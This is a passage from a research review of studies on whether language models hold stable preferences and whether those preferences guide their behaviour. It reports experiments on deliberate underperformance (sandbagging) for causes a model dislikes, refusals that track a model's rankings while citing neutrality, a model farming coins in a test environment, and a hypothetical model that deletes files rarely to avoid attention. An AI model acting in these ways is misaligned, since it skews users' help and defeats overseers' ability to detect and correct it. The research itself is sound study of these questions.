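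Reversals can also become less common for reasons other than a clearer preference. Collins and James (2015) note that one experiment on people reduced reversals by replacing the usual pricing task with a market of several participants, which changed the kind of decision people were making. Similarly, a model at a high reasoning setting may calculate the average payoff of each bet and answer both questions from that. Kim and Hoffman, in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, let participants watch the bets being played before they decided. Classic reversals became less common, but classic and opposite reversals still occurred at unequal rates.

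### How much disagreement can noise explain?

Choices and prices can disagree even if both reflect a single stable preference. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows how much they can disagree when each method adds its own random error. Suppose someone prefers the safer of two bets but is more careless when choosing than when pricing. They might choose the safer bet 60% of the time and price it above the riskier one 90% of the time. Although these rates differ, both are above 50% because the person is more likely to favour the bet they prefer under either method.

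If errors are equally likely in either direction, one stable preference can produce almost any pair of rates on the same side of 50%, but not rates on opposite sides. A model that chooses the safer bet 80% of the time and prices it higher 35% of the time therefore fails the test. A model with rates of 90% and 60% passes, even though its inconsistency rate is 42% and the minimum disagreement is 30%.

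The inconsistency rate in the gamble experiment has a simple connection to this test, because it can be rewritten as

½ − 2(c − ½)(q − ½)

This rate is above 50% only when c and q are on opposite sides of one half. The averages of 48.4% and 30.7% are both below 50%, so they don't by themselves rule out a single noisy preference. But if no pair of bets had a rate above 50%, an average of 48.4% means that nearly all pairs were close to 50%. That requires either the choices or the price comparisons to be almost evenly split, which ties in price could cause. Without such a split, some pairs must have been real reversals.

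Counting the pairs above 50% would be more informative than averaging them. Ten samples per question are too few to classify a pair near 50%, but an experimenter could easily collect hundreds. As O'Donoghue and colleagues point out, experiments on people almost always pool answers from many individuals instead, which makes the test far weaker.

They applied it to 323 earlier experiments anyway. In 72% of these, people chose the safer bet more often than they priced it higher. This gap is the usual evidence that human preferences are unstable. But the two rates were on opposite sides of 50% in only 45% of the experiments, and by a statistically clear margin in only 20%. The other 80% were compatible with stable preferences.

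A more sensitive analysis by O'Donoghue and colleagues gave a different answer. They used data from two recent papers in which the same people had made choices and stated values, and assumed that preferences and errors both follow bell curves. Under that assumption, they could reject stable average preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. Choices were more cautious than valuations in about half of the groups and less cautious in the rest. Since people also fail this demanding test, a model that fails it isn't necessarily less consistent than a person.

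### Prices for one item and for a swap

Two kinds of question about price can also produce inconsistent answers, even when neither involves a gamble. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a short description of a user's priorities, such as keeping a trip short, and asked them two kinds of question about what the user would pay. In one, the models estimated the most the user would pay for a single item, such as a flight. In the other, they saw two flights with their listed prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change for the user to like both equally.

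The answers should be related because an offer is worth the item's value minus its price. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $400 for a fast flight and up to $300 for a slow one. If the fast flight costs $360 and the slow one $220, the user gains $40 from the fast flight and $80 from the slow one. The slow flight's price could therefore rise by $40 before the two offers became equally good. If the model answers $70 when asked directly for this increase, the two methods disagree by $30, or about 10% of the average listed price.

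Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 such questions about flights, apartments and hotel rooms, repeating each question 15 times. They split each model's answers into nine groups, one for each combination of item type and user description. For each group, they found the set of values, one per item, that best reproduced the average answers. These values could be anything, so a poor fit can't result from a wrong assumption about, say, how users weigh space against rent.

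Even a perfectly consistent model would leave some error, because an average of 15 answers is noisy. To estimate how much, the researchers generated artificial answers that fitted one set of values exactly, apart from random variation copied from the model's real answers. They refitted the values to 2,000 such datasets and checked how often the error was at least as large as it was for the real answers. A group failed if this happened less than about 0.6% of the time, a threshold made strict because they tested nine groups.

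Five models failed in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. The size of the error varied much more between types of item than between models:

| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Comparisons where the two methods favour opposite offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 4 of 48 |
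| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 1 of 48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 2 of 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 5 of 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 1 of 48 |

The errors are percentages of the average listed price, and the last column includes only reversals too large to be sampling error. Qwen failed the fewest tests but had the largest errors on flights and hotels. Its answers were probably too noisy for the test to detect inconsistency reliably.

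For flights and apartments, the errors are small enough that one utility function would be a good approximation, even though the test rejects an exact fit. The two methods clearly favoured opposite offers in only 19 of the 288 comparisons (6.6%) across all models and items. The hotel errors are much larger, but they may be partly reasonable. The rooms differed only in star rating, and their listed prices ran from $100 to $1,000 a night. A model might treat a price of $100 for a five-star room as a sign that something is wrong with it. The fitted values can't account for this, because they assume that an item is worth the same whatever its listed price.

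Ford and colleagues also checked whether answers to the second kind of question agreed with each other. They compared the answer to a direct question about two offers with the sum of the answers to two questions that linked those offers through a third. The two results clearly favoured opposite offers in only 7 of 576 comparisons (1.2%), so answers were more consistent within this method than between the two methods.

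Answers within the method agreed less when the researchers divided a change, such as a shorter flight, into many small steps. With two steps, the sum of the answers for the steps differed from the direct answer by 5.7% of the price for Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.3% for GPT-OSS 120B. With sixteen steps, the differences were 17.1% and 36.2%. There were only four series, so the exact figures are uncertain. The differences may have grown because the models gave each tiny improvement a round amount that was slightly too large or too small, and the errors added up.

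These models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether the models have stable preferences of their own. A person with settled tastes could still be bad at guessing what a stranger would pay for a hotel. Ford and colleagues had no human data for comparison, and suggest giving people the same questions to see whether models are less consistent than people.

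### Rating, choosing and writing

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings, choices and free answers, but not prices, on the same 5,144 situations. The situations came from four collections and ranged from everyday dilemmas to conflicts over the use of AI. The study tested 35 configurations, each a fixed combination of a model and its settings. All used open-weight models, such as Llama 3 8B and Qwen3.6 27B, at temperature 0.

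Each situation came with two possible responses, or five in one of the collections. In the rating task, a model rated one response at a time by picking one of six phrases, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". In the choice task, it was given two responses, in both orders, and chose the one closer to what it would do or endorse. In the writing task, it received only the situation and wrote what should be done and why.

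The researchers could compare ratings with choices in 17 of the 35 configurations. Most of the other 18 were base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, and they rarely answered in the required form. All 17 chose the higher-rated response more often than chance would predict in every collection. In the ten configurations that met all the paper's requirements for reporting a result, ratings and choices agreed a median of 73% of the time, with a range from 67% to 86%. The other seven had too few usable answers in at least one collection.

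The 73% figure understates the agreement, because the researchers counted a pair as half right when both responses had the same rating. Ties are likely with only six phrases to choose from. If 40% of pairs were tied, for instance, ratings and choices would have agreed on 88% of the rest.

Free answers are harder to compare because the model can write something that matches neither response. Chetvergov and colleagues used automated scorers to measure how strongly each text supported the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, then ranked the values for each task. The median correlation between a model's rankings was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and free answers, and 0.43 for ratings and free answers.

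The lower correlations may be due as much to the scorers as to the models. Ratings and choices use the same prewritten responses, so the same scores, including any mistakes, go into both rankings. Each free answer, however, is a new text that has to be scored separately. The main scorer found none of the ten values in 47% of the free answers, while another found several in nearly all of them. Scoring mistakes would lower the correlations even if the model had the same priorities in every task. No configuration had enough scored text in all four collections to meet the paper's standard for claiming a shared profile.

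A model's answers about a single situation can still differ between tasks in ways that don't depend on a scorer. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and building a support network. When choosing between pairs, it picked a different response over all four alternatives, regardless of the order in which each pair was shown. Its free answer recommended consulting a divorce attorney and making a plan. These could all be sensible parts of the same advice, but a researcher who used only one task would reach a different conclusion about the model's top priority depending on which task it was.

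To compare writing and choosing without a scorer, Chetvergov and colleagues later showed each model its own free answer next to a prewritten response and had it choose between them. In all 17 configurations that met the requirements for this test, the model preferred its own answer. The median configuration chose its own answer in both orders in at least 79% of comparisons, averaged across the collections. The model had no memory of writing that answer, so something in the text must have led the model to favor it again.

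This is good evidence of continuity between the two tasks, but it may not reflect the model's values. The free answer explains what to do and why, and can suggest a compromise, while many of the prewritten responses only describe an action, so any model might prefer the free answer because it is fuller. Showing the model another model's free answer as the alternative would test this.

### Different measures or no stable preference?

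Psychologists and economists have disagreed about what to conclude when two methods of measuring preferences give different answers. Many psychologists concluded that people have no stable preferences and construct an answer to suit each question. Khan and colleagues concluded much the same about language models after experimenting with survey formats. Some economists argued that people do have stable preferences and that at least one of the methods measures them badly.

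Language models' answers are too orderly to fit the strongest version of the first view, that nothing is stable. Ratings predict choices, and estimates made with the same kind of price question mostly agree. In the experiment where GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose among twelve tasks, the models also chose between sequences of two tasks, such as a poem followed by a guide to building a water filter. The rating of a sequence rose with the sum of its two tasks' ratings, so the ratings from one set of choices helped to predict the other set.

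The sums didn't work perfectly. GPT-5 mini rated sequences of the most harmful tasks as less bad than the sums predicted. Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred many single tasks to doing nothing, but preferred doing nothing to sequences of those same tasks. Simple addition can't account for this pattern, but the pattern isn't necessarily irrational, since someone can enjoy one film and not want to sit through two.

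Noise could explain part of the difference in size between the ratings from free replies and those from forced choices. The ratings come from a Bradley–Terry model, in which more random answers shrink every rating towards zero even if the language model's preferences stay the same. Noise alone could explain the difference if multiplying all the free-reply ratings by one number made them match the forced-choice ratings. If some tasks still moved relative to others after this scaling, the format would have changed the preferences themselves.

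For bets, a version of the experiment by Loomes and Pogrebna would help decide between the two views. The experimenter would have a model choose hundreds of times between each bet and a series of sure sums, rather than ask it for a price, and find the sum at which its choices split evenly. If the reversals disappeared, the model would have a consistent ranking of bets, and the reversals would come from how it sets prices. If the model still preferred the P-bet to the $-bet, but its choices split evenly at a higher sum for the $-bet, those choices would form a cycle, and no single ranking would fit even the model's choices alone.

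The first outcome seems more likely, given how people behave and how consistent models' answers are within a single method. But it wouldn't fully confirm the economists' view. A model's choices could give one ranking and its prices a different but equally consistent one, and the answers alone wouldn't show which is the real one. There would be more reason to treat one ranking as real if it also predicted what the model does when nobody is asking about its preferences.

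## Do a model's stated preferences guide what it does in separate episodes?

A model's stated preferences are a good guide to what it will recommend in another episode, a fair guide to which tasks it will pick, and a poor guide to how well it will do them. For example, a model that consistently ranks one cause above another doesn't write a better essay when a prize for the essay would go to the cause it prefers.

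### Advice and refusals

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran one of the most direct experiments on this question. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) questioned five leading models from two companies about 72 entities a person might donate to. They call the models A to E and don't identify them or the kind of entity.

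They first measured each model's preferences in two ways. The model chose between two entities at a time, for all 2,556 pairs, five times per pair with the order alternating. It also ranked 36 of the entities in a single answer. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 in every model. As a check, the models also sorted the same names alphabetically, which they did almost perfectly. The alphabetical order was almost unrelated to the order of preference.

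In separate episodes, a user who had just won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two entities to give it to. The rankings implied by the models' advice correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

These figures are very high, but asking for advice is close to asking for a preference. In the preference question, the model had to select the entity with "the most positive impact on the world" and reply with the name the user should choose. Someone who wants advice on making a donation do good is asking nearly the same question. The $100,000 prompt also included an instruction to give more to more useful entities. So the result is mainly further evidence that a broad ranking holds when the question is reworded. It still matters to users, who receive the model's ranking as advice.

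The ranking may also reflect a belief more than a preference. A person can think a malaria charity does the most good and still prefer to support the local theatre.

Refusals are more informative because they aren't answers to the preference question. The models often declined to choose, so in the main experiments Slama and colleagues made them begin by stating that they would comply. To study refusals, the researchers removed this requirement and counted how many times they had to ask, up to 100, to get a valid answer. All five models needed more attempts when the question involved entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. The number of attempts rose most steeply when the model ranked both entities low.

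The models' reasons for refusing also changed with their rankings. Three of the models called the choice a personal decision in 96% to 99% of refusals about entities in the top quarter of their rankings. For entities in the bottom quarter, they did so in 51% to 61% of refusals, and they more often said that they had to remain neutral. The user's question was the same in both cases, so a reader would not have learned from any one refusal that the model's opinion of the entity made a refusal more likely.

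Training may have taught the models both to rate controversial entities lower and to be wary of recommending them, so they could have refused without aiming to keep money from entities they disliked. Slama and colleagues think their results probably come from learned associations rather than the pursuit of goals.

### Picking tasks and topics

A model's rating of a task also predicts whether it will pick that task later. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do tasks from a pool of 1,305, which ranged from planning a holiday to counting to a billion. When asked again, the models gave ratings that had an average correlation of 0.88 with their earlier ones. Most models' ratings changed by about 5 points, and Llama's by 16.

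In separate sessions, the models saw two tasks and had to choose one and do it. They tended to choose the one they had rated higher. When a model chose the same task twice, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average. When it switched, the two ratings did not differ significantly, as we would expect if models mostly switch when their ratings are close.

The link between a model's ratings of tasks and its choices between them is reliable but can be weak. The coefficients relating the gap in ratings to the choice are all above 0.016 per point. If these are logistic coefficients, a model with a coefficient of 0.016 would choose a task it rated 50 points higher only about 69% of the time.

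Nahum and colleagues stopped the output just before the model began the task, but Wang and colleagues made their models do the work. *Social Priors* (2026) uses the same method with 30 creative tasks and 30 tedious ones, because tedium is, according to the paper, the largest known preference in this area of research. In such experiments the model commits itself to something, which it doesn't when it chooses between a kayak and a storage account. But the measurement is still a choice between two letters, made before the work starts, so it can't show whether the model would put more effort into a task it likes.

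It is also hard to say what a dislike of tedium consists of. Wang and colleagues measured effort by the number of tokens a model produced, including any reasoning. They acknowledge that token count is only a proxy for effort, and that other features correlated with their labels for questions and tasks may drive the choices.

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared the preferences models stated with where the models went. They asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, using three wordings and 100 calls for each. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often named consciousness, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 more often named AI and creativity.

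Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room held letters on the model's favourite topics. The other three held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. After a tour of all four rooms, the model could go where it liked, read letters or wait. In a second version, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the criticism room cost 2. In a third, the model earned 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for entering the criticism room. The researchers ran each version ten times per model.

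| Model | Letters read in favourite room, no coins | When it cost the most | When it paid the least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | about 19% |

Without coins, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 went to the favourite room first in 19 of their 20 sessions, compared with the five expected by chance. Sonnet 3.7 spread its reading almost evenly, so its stated interests predicted very little.

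The results with coins are harder to interpret. Nobody told the models what coins were for, and Opus 4 sometimes behaved as if it had run out when it had plenty left. Models also gained or lost coins when they entered a room, not when they read a letter, so a model could pay once and read many letters, or walk in and out to collect rewards. Sonnet 3.7 spent most of its time collecting rewards this way, earning an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes. Tagliabue and Dung argue that a tenfold price difference should have driven reading in the favourite room close to zero, so even 25% suggests a strong preference. But their argument depends on the models caring about coins and paying for each letter.

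The sessions without coins are better evidence, at least for the two Claude 4 models. But those models named similar topics, so the experiment can't show that each followed its own interests. Any Claude 4 model might spend time on letters about consciousness, whatever it had said beforehand. Giving a model letters on another model's favourite topics would help test this.

The models' reports of their own wellbeing were less stable than their favourite topics. Tagliabue and Dung gave them a 42-item questionnaire about it, with possible totals from 42 to 294. Asking Opus 4 to put its answer in a code block raised its average from 178 to 204, although the standard deviation between runs was only about 5. Putting an unrelated dialogue before each item raised Sonnet 3.7's average from 210 to 253. Within each version of the questionnaire, a model's answers were mostly consistent with each other,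 even though it answered every item in a fresh episode. But because the totals changed so much between versions, it would be difficult to say which score a model's behaviour should match.

### General principles and concrete decisions

Predicting a decision from a general principle is harder than predicting one choice from another. Gu and colleagues wrote 23 general questions about moral dilemmas, risk, fairness, reciprocity and other matters, and paired each with several concrete scenarios. They asked each general question in ten paraphrases. Let p be the share of those answers that endorse a principle, and q the share of concrete decisions that follow it. Their main measure of deviation is

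D = |q − p|

If a model endorses a principle 90% of the time and follows it in half of the scenarios, D is 0.4. D averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both models deviated little on equality and fairness (0.203 and 0.248). GPT-4.1 deviated most on reciprocity (0.617), and Gemini on a miscellaneous group of questions (0.632).

Sampling error accounts for some of this. If each share came from ten answers, a model that was evenly split on both kinds of question would show an average deviation of about 0.18. A deviation also doesn't always reverse the preference. For example, a model that moves from 95% to 58% has a deviation of 0.37 but still follows the principle more than half the time.

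Gu and colleagues used a second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two distributions:

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Here the models differ more, with averages of 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini. The researchers conclude that context changes GPT-4.1's internal reasoning more deeply. But this measure is calculated from answers alone, and it is largest when the general answers are nearly unanimous. A fall from 99% to 62% and a rise from 50% to 87% are both changes of 0.37, but the fall produces more than three times as much divergence. GPT-4.1's higher figure could simply mean that it endorsed its general principles more firmly.

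Some of the deviations are consistent with the model's stated views. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and chose to swerve a car into one person to spare five pedestrians. It refused to swerve into two people. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths would swerve both times, but GPT-4.1 had endorsed only sacrificing one person to save five.

Another general question was whether people put physical attractiveness before money when choosing a partner. GPT-4.1 answered yes, which is a claim about people and not a preference of its own. The concrete scenarios offered the same incomes and looks, but GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner when told that it was Peter and the higher earner when told that it was Kate. These two choices are hard to reconcile, regardless of the answer to the general question. When asked to explain Kate's choice, GPT-4.1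 cited compatibility and did not mention her gender, the only thing that had changed.

The results also depend on which answers models are allowed to give. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral replies to 84% of the general questions on average, so Gu and colleagues left it out of their comparison, although it did choose in the concrete scenarios. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of neutral answers in 24 models. When models could answer neutrally or abstain on questions about their preferences, the researchers could exclude weak preferences, and the remaining ones predicted forced decisions much better. But when the models could also abstain from the decisions, they abstained so often that the correlation between stated preferences and decisions fell to around zero or below.

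A figure such as 0.371 therefore depends on the format as well as the model. Mahajan and colleagues also tried putting a model's stated preferences into its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. This didn't reliably make its decisions on a set of AI-risk dilemmas match those preferences.

### Does a model work better for a cause it prefers?

Slama and colleagues tested this with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. A user told the model that a correct answer would win $1,000 for a particular entity in a competition. The researchers asked the same 9,427 questions for each of the 72 entities and compared the model's accuracy with its preferences. This tested a basic condition of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, because a model can't underperform for the sake of a preference that doesn't affect its work.

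The table gives the correlations between preference and each kind of behaviour. A positive number means the behaviour favoured the entities the model preferred.

| Model | Donation advice | Willingness to advise | Accuracy on BoolQ | Willingness to answer BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.15 | Never refused |
| B | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.55 | Never refused |
| C | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
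| D | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.24 | −0.54 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.10 | 0.23 |

Models B and C were significantly more accurate for entities they preferred. Model D tended to be less accurate for entities it preferred, and the difference was significant on a second set of 3,270 questions. Before the experiment, the researchers decided to count an effect in two models as weak evidence of a general pattern.

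The effects were also tiny. Model C answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 questions out of 9,427. The correlation with the preference ranking is still 0.64 because averaging over thousands of questions removes most of the noise, so even a very small effect can produce a high correlation.

Model D's results make it harder to explain the differences by preference, because it refused more often and did slightly worse when the money would go to entities it preferred. An entity's name in the prompt may have small side effects that happen to line up with the ranking in different directions in different models. That seems simpler than supposing that preferences help in models B and C and hurt in D.

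Slama and colleagues found no significant effects on longer tasks. The models worked as agents, with web search and the ability to run code, on 53 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 16 cybersecurity challenges from Cybench. The researchers used only each model's five most preferred and five least preferred entities, with five runs per task and entity, which gives 1,325 runs per group for GAIA and 400 for Cybench. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between the groups could be as high as 2 percentage points for GAIA and 3.5 for Cybench. The experiment could have detected a drop of about ten points, but not an effect as small as the one on BoolQ.

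Writing leaves more room for effort to vary. Zhou and Ackerman offered their seven models prizes from the top or bottom third of each model's own ranking, but which prize a model was offered made no detectable difference to its writing either. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, gives one of the prompts. The model enters an essay competition on whether cities should expand bike lanes even if that means less street parking. If it wins, a sponsor will pay for a project that saves 60 giant pandas. The matching prompt is identical except for the outcome.

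A panel of three other models judged each pair of texts in both orders. Zhou and Ackerman ran three further comparisons in the same way. The percentages show how often the version named first won, leaving out ties:

| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
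| Urged to try hard or not | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

The high-ranked outcome showed a significant advantage in none of the 28 combinations of model and task, while urging showed a significant advantage in 25. The difference in the main comparison is even smaller than 51.2% suggests, because that figure leaves out the 54% of pairs that the judges called a tie. Across all pairs, the high-ranked outcome produced the better text in about 1 more pair per 100 than it produced the worse text, or about 3 more at the upper end of the confidence interval.

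Zhou and Ackerman found that wider gaps in utility did not produce detectably bigger differences in quality, as they should have if the outcomes just weren't attractive enough. The slope for the size of the gap was 0.0040, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0123 to 0.0203. When they compared the high-ranked outcomes with a prompt that named no outcome, the slope for the outcome's utility was 0.0047 (−0.0060 to 0.0154), which is also indistinguishable from zero.

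In raw utility units, the win rate rose by 0.7 percentage points per unit, and the gaps ranged from 0.31 to 4.23 units. The widest gap would add about 3 points to the win rate over the narrowest, although the interval allows for about 12, so the trend alone can't rule out a moderate effect at the extremes. But the models clearly ranked more lives above fewer when the lives belonged to the same group, and even the offer of saving 1,000 people produced no better writing than no offer.

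The one exception was the 10% of pairs with the widest gaps, where the high-ranked outcome won 57.3% of the time. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* traces this entirely to the political policies and suggests that the models wrote worse for policies they ranked very low. For example, a nationwide ban on abortion was near the bottom of most rankings. If so, a strong dislike can lower the quality of a model's work, even though a strong liking doesn't raise it.

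### Were the models already doing their best?

Models are trained heavily to produce good answers, so they might already write as well as they can for any cause. Zhou and Ackerman reply that urging the models did improve their work. They also compared work written for high-ranked outcomes directly with work from the prompt that urging had easily beaten. The work for high-ranked outcomes won 48.6% of the time (interval 45.7% to 51.4%).

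That answers the objection for writing, but urging made no difference on standard tests of mathematics, science and coding, so the models were probably at their limit on those. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, for example, they solved 57.7% of problems with a high-ranked outcome, 59.5% with a low-ranked one and 57.3% with no outcome.

But a model that writes better when a user demands its best work is following an instruction, and the offer of a prize doesn't include one. The comparison shows that the models could have done better, but not that anything they wanted would have led them to do so.

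A commenter on the forum post objected that a model can probably tell the scenario is fake. In reply, the author cited the effect of harmful outcomes. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they also seemed to believe the scenario much more often than they doubted it, according to two other models that read the reasoning.

The point about harmful outcomes is weaker than it looks, because training teaches models to avoid helping with things like bioweapons, so a mention of bioweapons might make their writing worse whether or not they believe in the sponsor. Turning on reasoning didn't make the high-ranked outcomes any more effective, which is better evidence, but the researchers tested this on only the essay task, one of the four.

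Another commenter pointed to Nahum and colleagues, who found that models did better on tasks they had rated as more motivating, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.41 between the ratings and overall quality. But those tasks differ in difficulty as well as appeal. A model can't count to a billion in one answer, for example, and the models often explained low ratings by saying that a task was tedious or that they couldn't do it. The post suggests that when a model reports how much it likes a task, it may be predicting how well it will do. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the prize.

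Nahum and colleagues also changed the models' motivation by adding a sentence to the prompt while keeping the task the same. Describing the task as futile or meaningless reliably made the work worse. However, the sentence about futility included the words "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction to put in less effort. Promises and encouragement raised the models' reported motivation but had mixed effects on quality.

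### Which behaviour follows the ranking?

Models follow their stated preferences most closely when the later behaviour is also a choice, such as naming a donation, picking a task or entering a room. Mazeika and colleagues also tested choices, using open-ended questions, and the largest models named their highest-utility option over 60% of the time. Refusals match preferences fairly well when a user asks for advice, but inconsistently when a user asks for help with a task. The quality of a model's work hardly varies with its preferences, except perhaps when it strongly objects to the outcome.

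Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for this gap. Training models to be helpful may suppress preferences that would otherwise affect their work. Or the preferences may be shallow associations that produce a consistent ranking when a question calls for one but otherwise have little effect. If training suppresses the preferences, they could reappear in ambiguous situations or in models with less of that training. Comparing models at different stages of training would help decide between these explanations, but none of these experiments made that comparison.

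Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences that look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern, since they don't motivate the models. This is reasonable if the concern is that a model will work towards the outcomes it ranks highly. It is less reassuring about bias, because a model can give skewed advice without being motivated to bring about any outcome.

There is also the least evidence about the behaviour that would matter most, which is a model thinking about who benefits from its work and then deciding how hard to try. Slama and colleagues kept reasoning to a minimum to measure automatic responses, and Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models because of the cost.

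## Does more reasoning or a larger model make behaviour more consistent?

Most of the experiments on whether preferences guide behaviour gave models little or no time to reason. In ordinary use, models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they act, and they have become much more capable, so their behaviour could be more or less consistent than those experiments suggest. Larger models usually give more consistent answers. Answers vary more when a model happens to reason for longer than usual, but for most models they vary slightly less when a developer gives the model a larger allowance for reasoning.

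Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether advanced AI will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They mostly ran models many times on tasks with a right answer and calculated how much of the error came from repeating the same mistake. They didn't measure preferences. They concluded that errors become less consistent as models reason for longer, and that this makes the steady pursuit of a wrong goal less likely. Critics objected to both the measure and the conclusion.

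### Repeated mistakes and scattered mistakes

Suppose a model writes a program 30 times, and each version either passes a test (1) or fails it (0). The target is to pass every time. If y is the result of one run and ȳ is the average over all runs, then

average of (1 − y)² = (1 − ȳ)² + average of (y − ȳ)²

The left side is the error. The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far the model's average result is from the target. The second is the variance, which measures how much single runs differ from that average. Hägele and colleagues originally called the variance's share of the error "incoherence", and later "error-incoherence":

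error-incoherence = variance / (squared bias + variance)

If the program passes in 80% of runs, the error is 0.2, the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16, so error-incoherence is 0.16/0.2, or 80%. If it fails every time, error-incoherence is 0%. For a set of tests, the researchers divide the sum of the variances by the total error.

An example that isn't in the paper shows what the measure can miss. Suppose a model should never delete a company's files, but does so in a share p of runs. If a deletion counts as 1 and the target is 0, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). Together they make p, so error-incoherence is

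p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p

A model that deletes the files in 3% of runs has an error-incoherence of 97%, whether it occasionally mistypes a command or aims to harm the company and acts only rarely to avoid attention.

A high figure doesn't mean that the failures differ. Suppose the model can do three kinds of damage. If it does only one kind, in 3% of runs, the squared-error formula for several options gives 97%. If it does each kind in 1% of runs, the formula gives 98%.

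Error-incoherence does show whether a failure depends on the prompt, and so whether rerunning a prompt that failed once is likely to produce the failure again. For example, 100 prompts might have an overall deletion rate of 3%. If three of them lead to a deletion every time and the rest never do, error-incoherence is 0%. If each of the 100 leads to a deletion in 3% of runs, it is 97%.

### Exams, software, safety questions and a toy optimiser

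In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, collecting at least 30 samples per question or task. They also trained some very small models of their own for the last test.

| Test | What the model had to do | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answer difficult science questions with several options | Its answers with the correct one |
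| MMLU | Answer 5,700 exam questions on many subjects | Its answers with the correct one |
| SWE-bench | Fix 500 real software problems | The unit tests passed, with passing them all |
| Model-Written Evals | Answer questions about AI risk, such as whether it would accept being disconnected | Its answers with the desired one, or with each other |
| Synthetic optimiser | Imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a curved surface | The end points with the lowest point |

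On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 samples came from running ten prompts three times each, with a different set of example questions in each prompt. The variance therefore includes the effects of both changing the prompt and rerunning it.

The main GPQA results for Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini use probabilities, because the researchers asked these models how likely each option was to be correct. For the multiple-choice tests, they also replaced squared errors with a version based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

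average error = −log f̄(correct) + average KL(f̄ ‖ f)

Here f is the set of probabilities from one run, and f̄ is the geometric mean of these probabilities across runs, rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives the correct one of two options a probability of 0.9 in one run and 0.1 in another. The mean gives each option 0.5, and error-incoherence is 42%. It would be 39% if calculated from squared errors. Hägele and colleagues found similar patterns with both versions of the measure.

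The safety questions were also asked in an open-ended format with no right answer, so bias could not be defined. The researchers used an OpenAI model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how far these lists were from their average. Answers that take the same position can still differ on this measure because they are worded differently.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

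Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by each model's average reasoning length and compared equal-sized groups. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on GPQA and with the number of actions on SWE-bench. On GPQA, the rise was almost identical for Qwen3 models of every size, although the larger ones made fewer errors.

On safety questions about survival instinct, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length. But the appendix leaves out question sets with no noticeable trend, so the safety questions give weaker support to the paper's claim that this pattern holds across all tasks. The variation in open-ended answers also rose with reasoning length, with a few exceptions.

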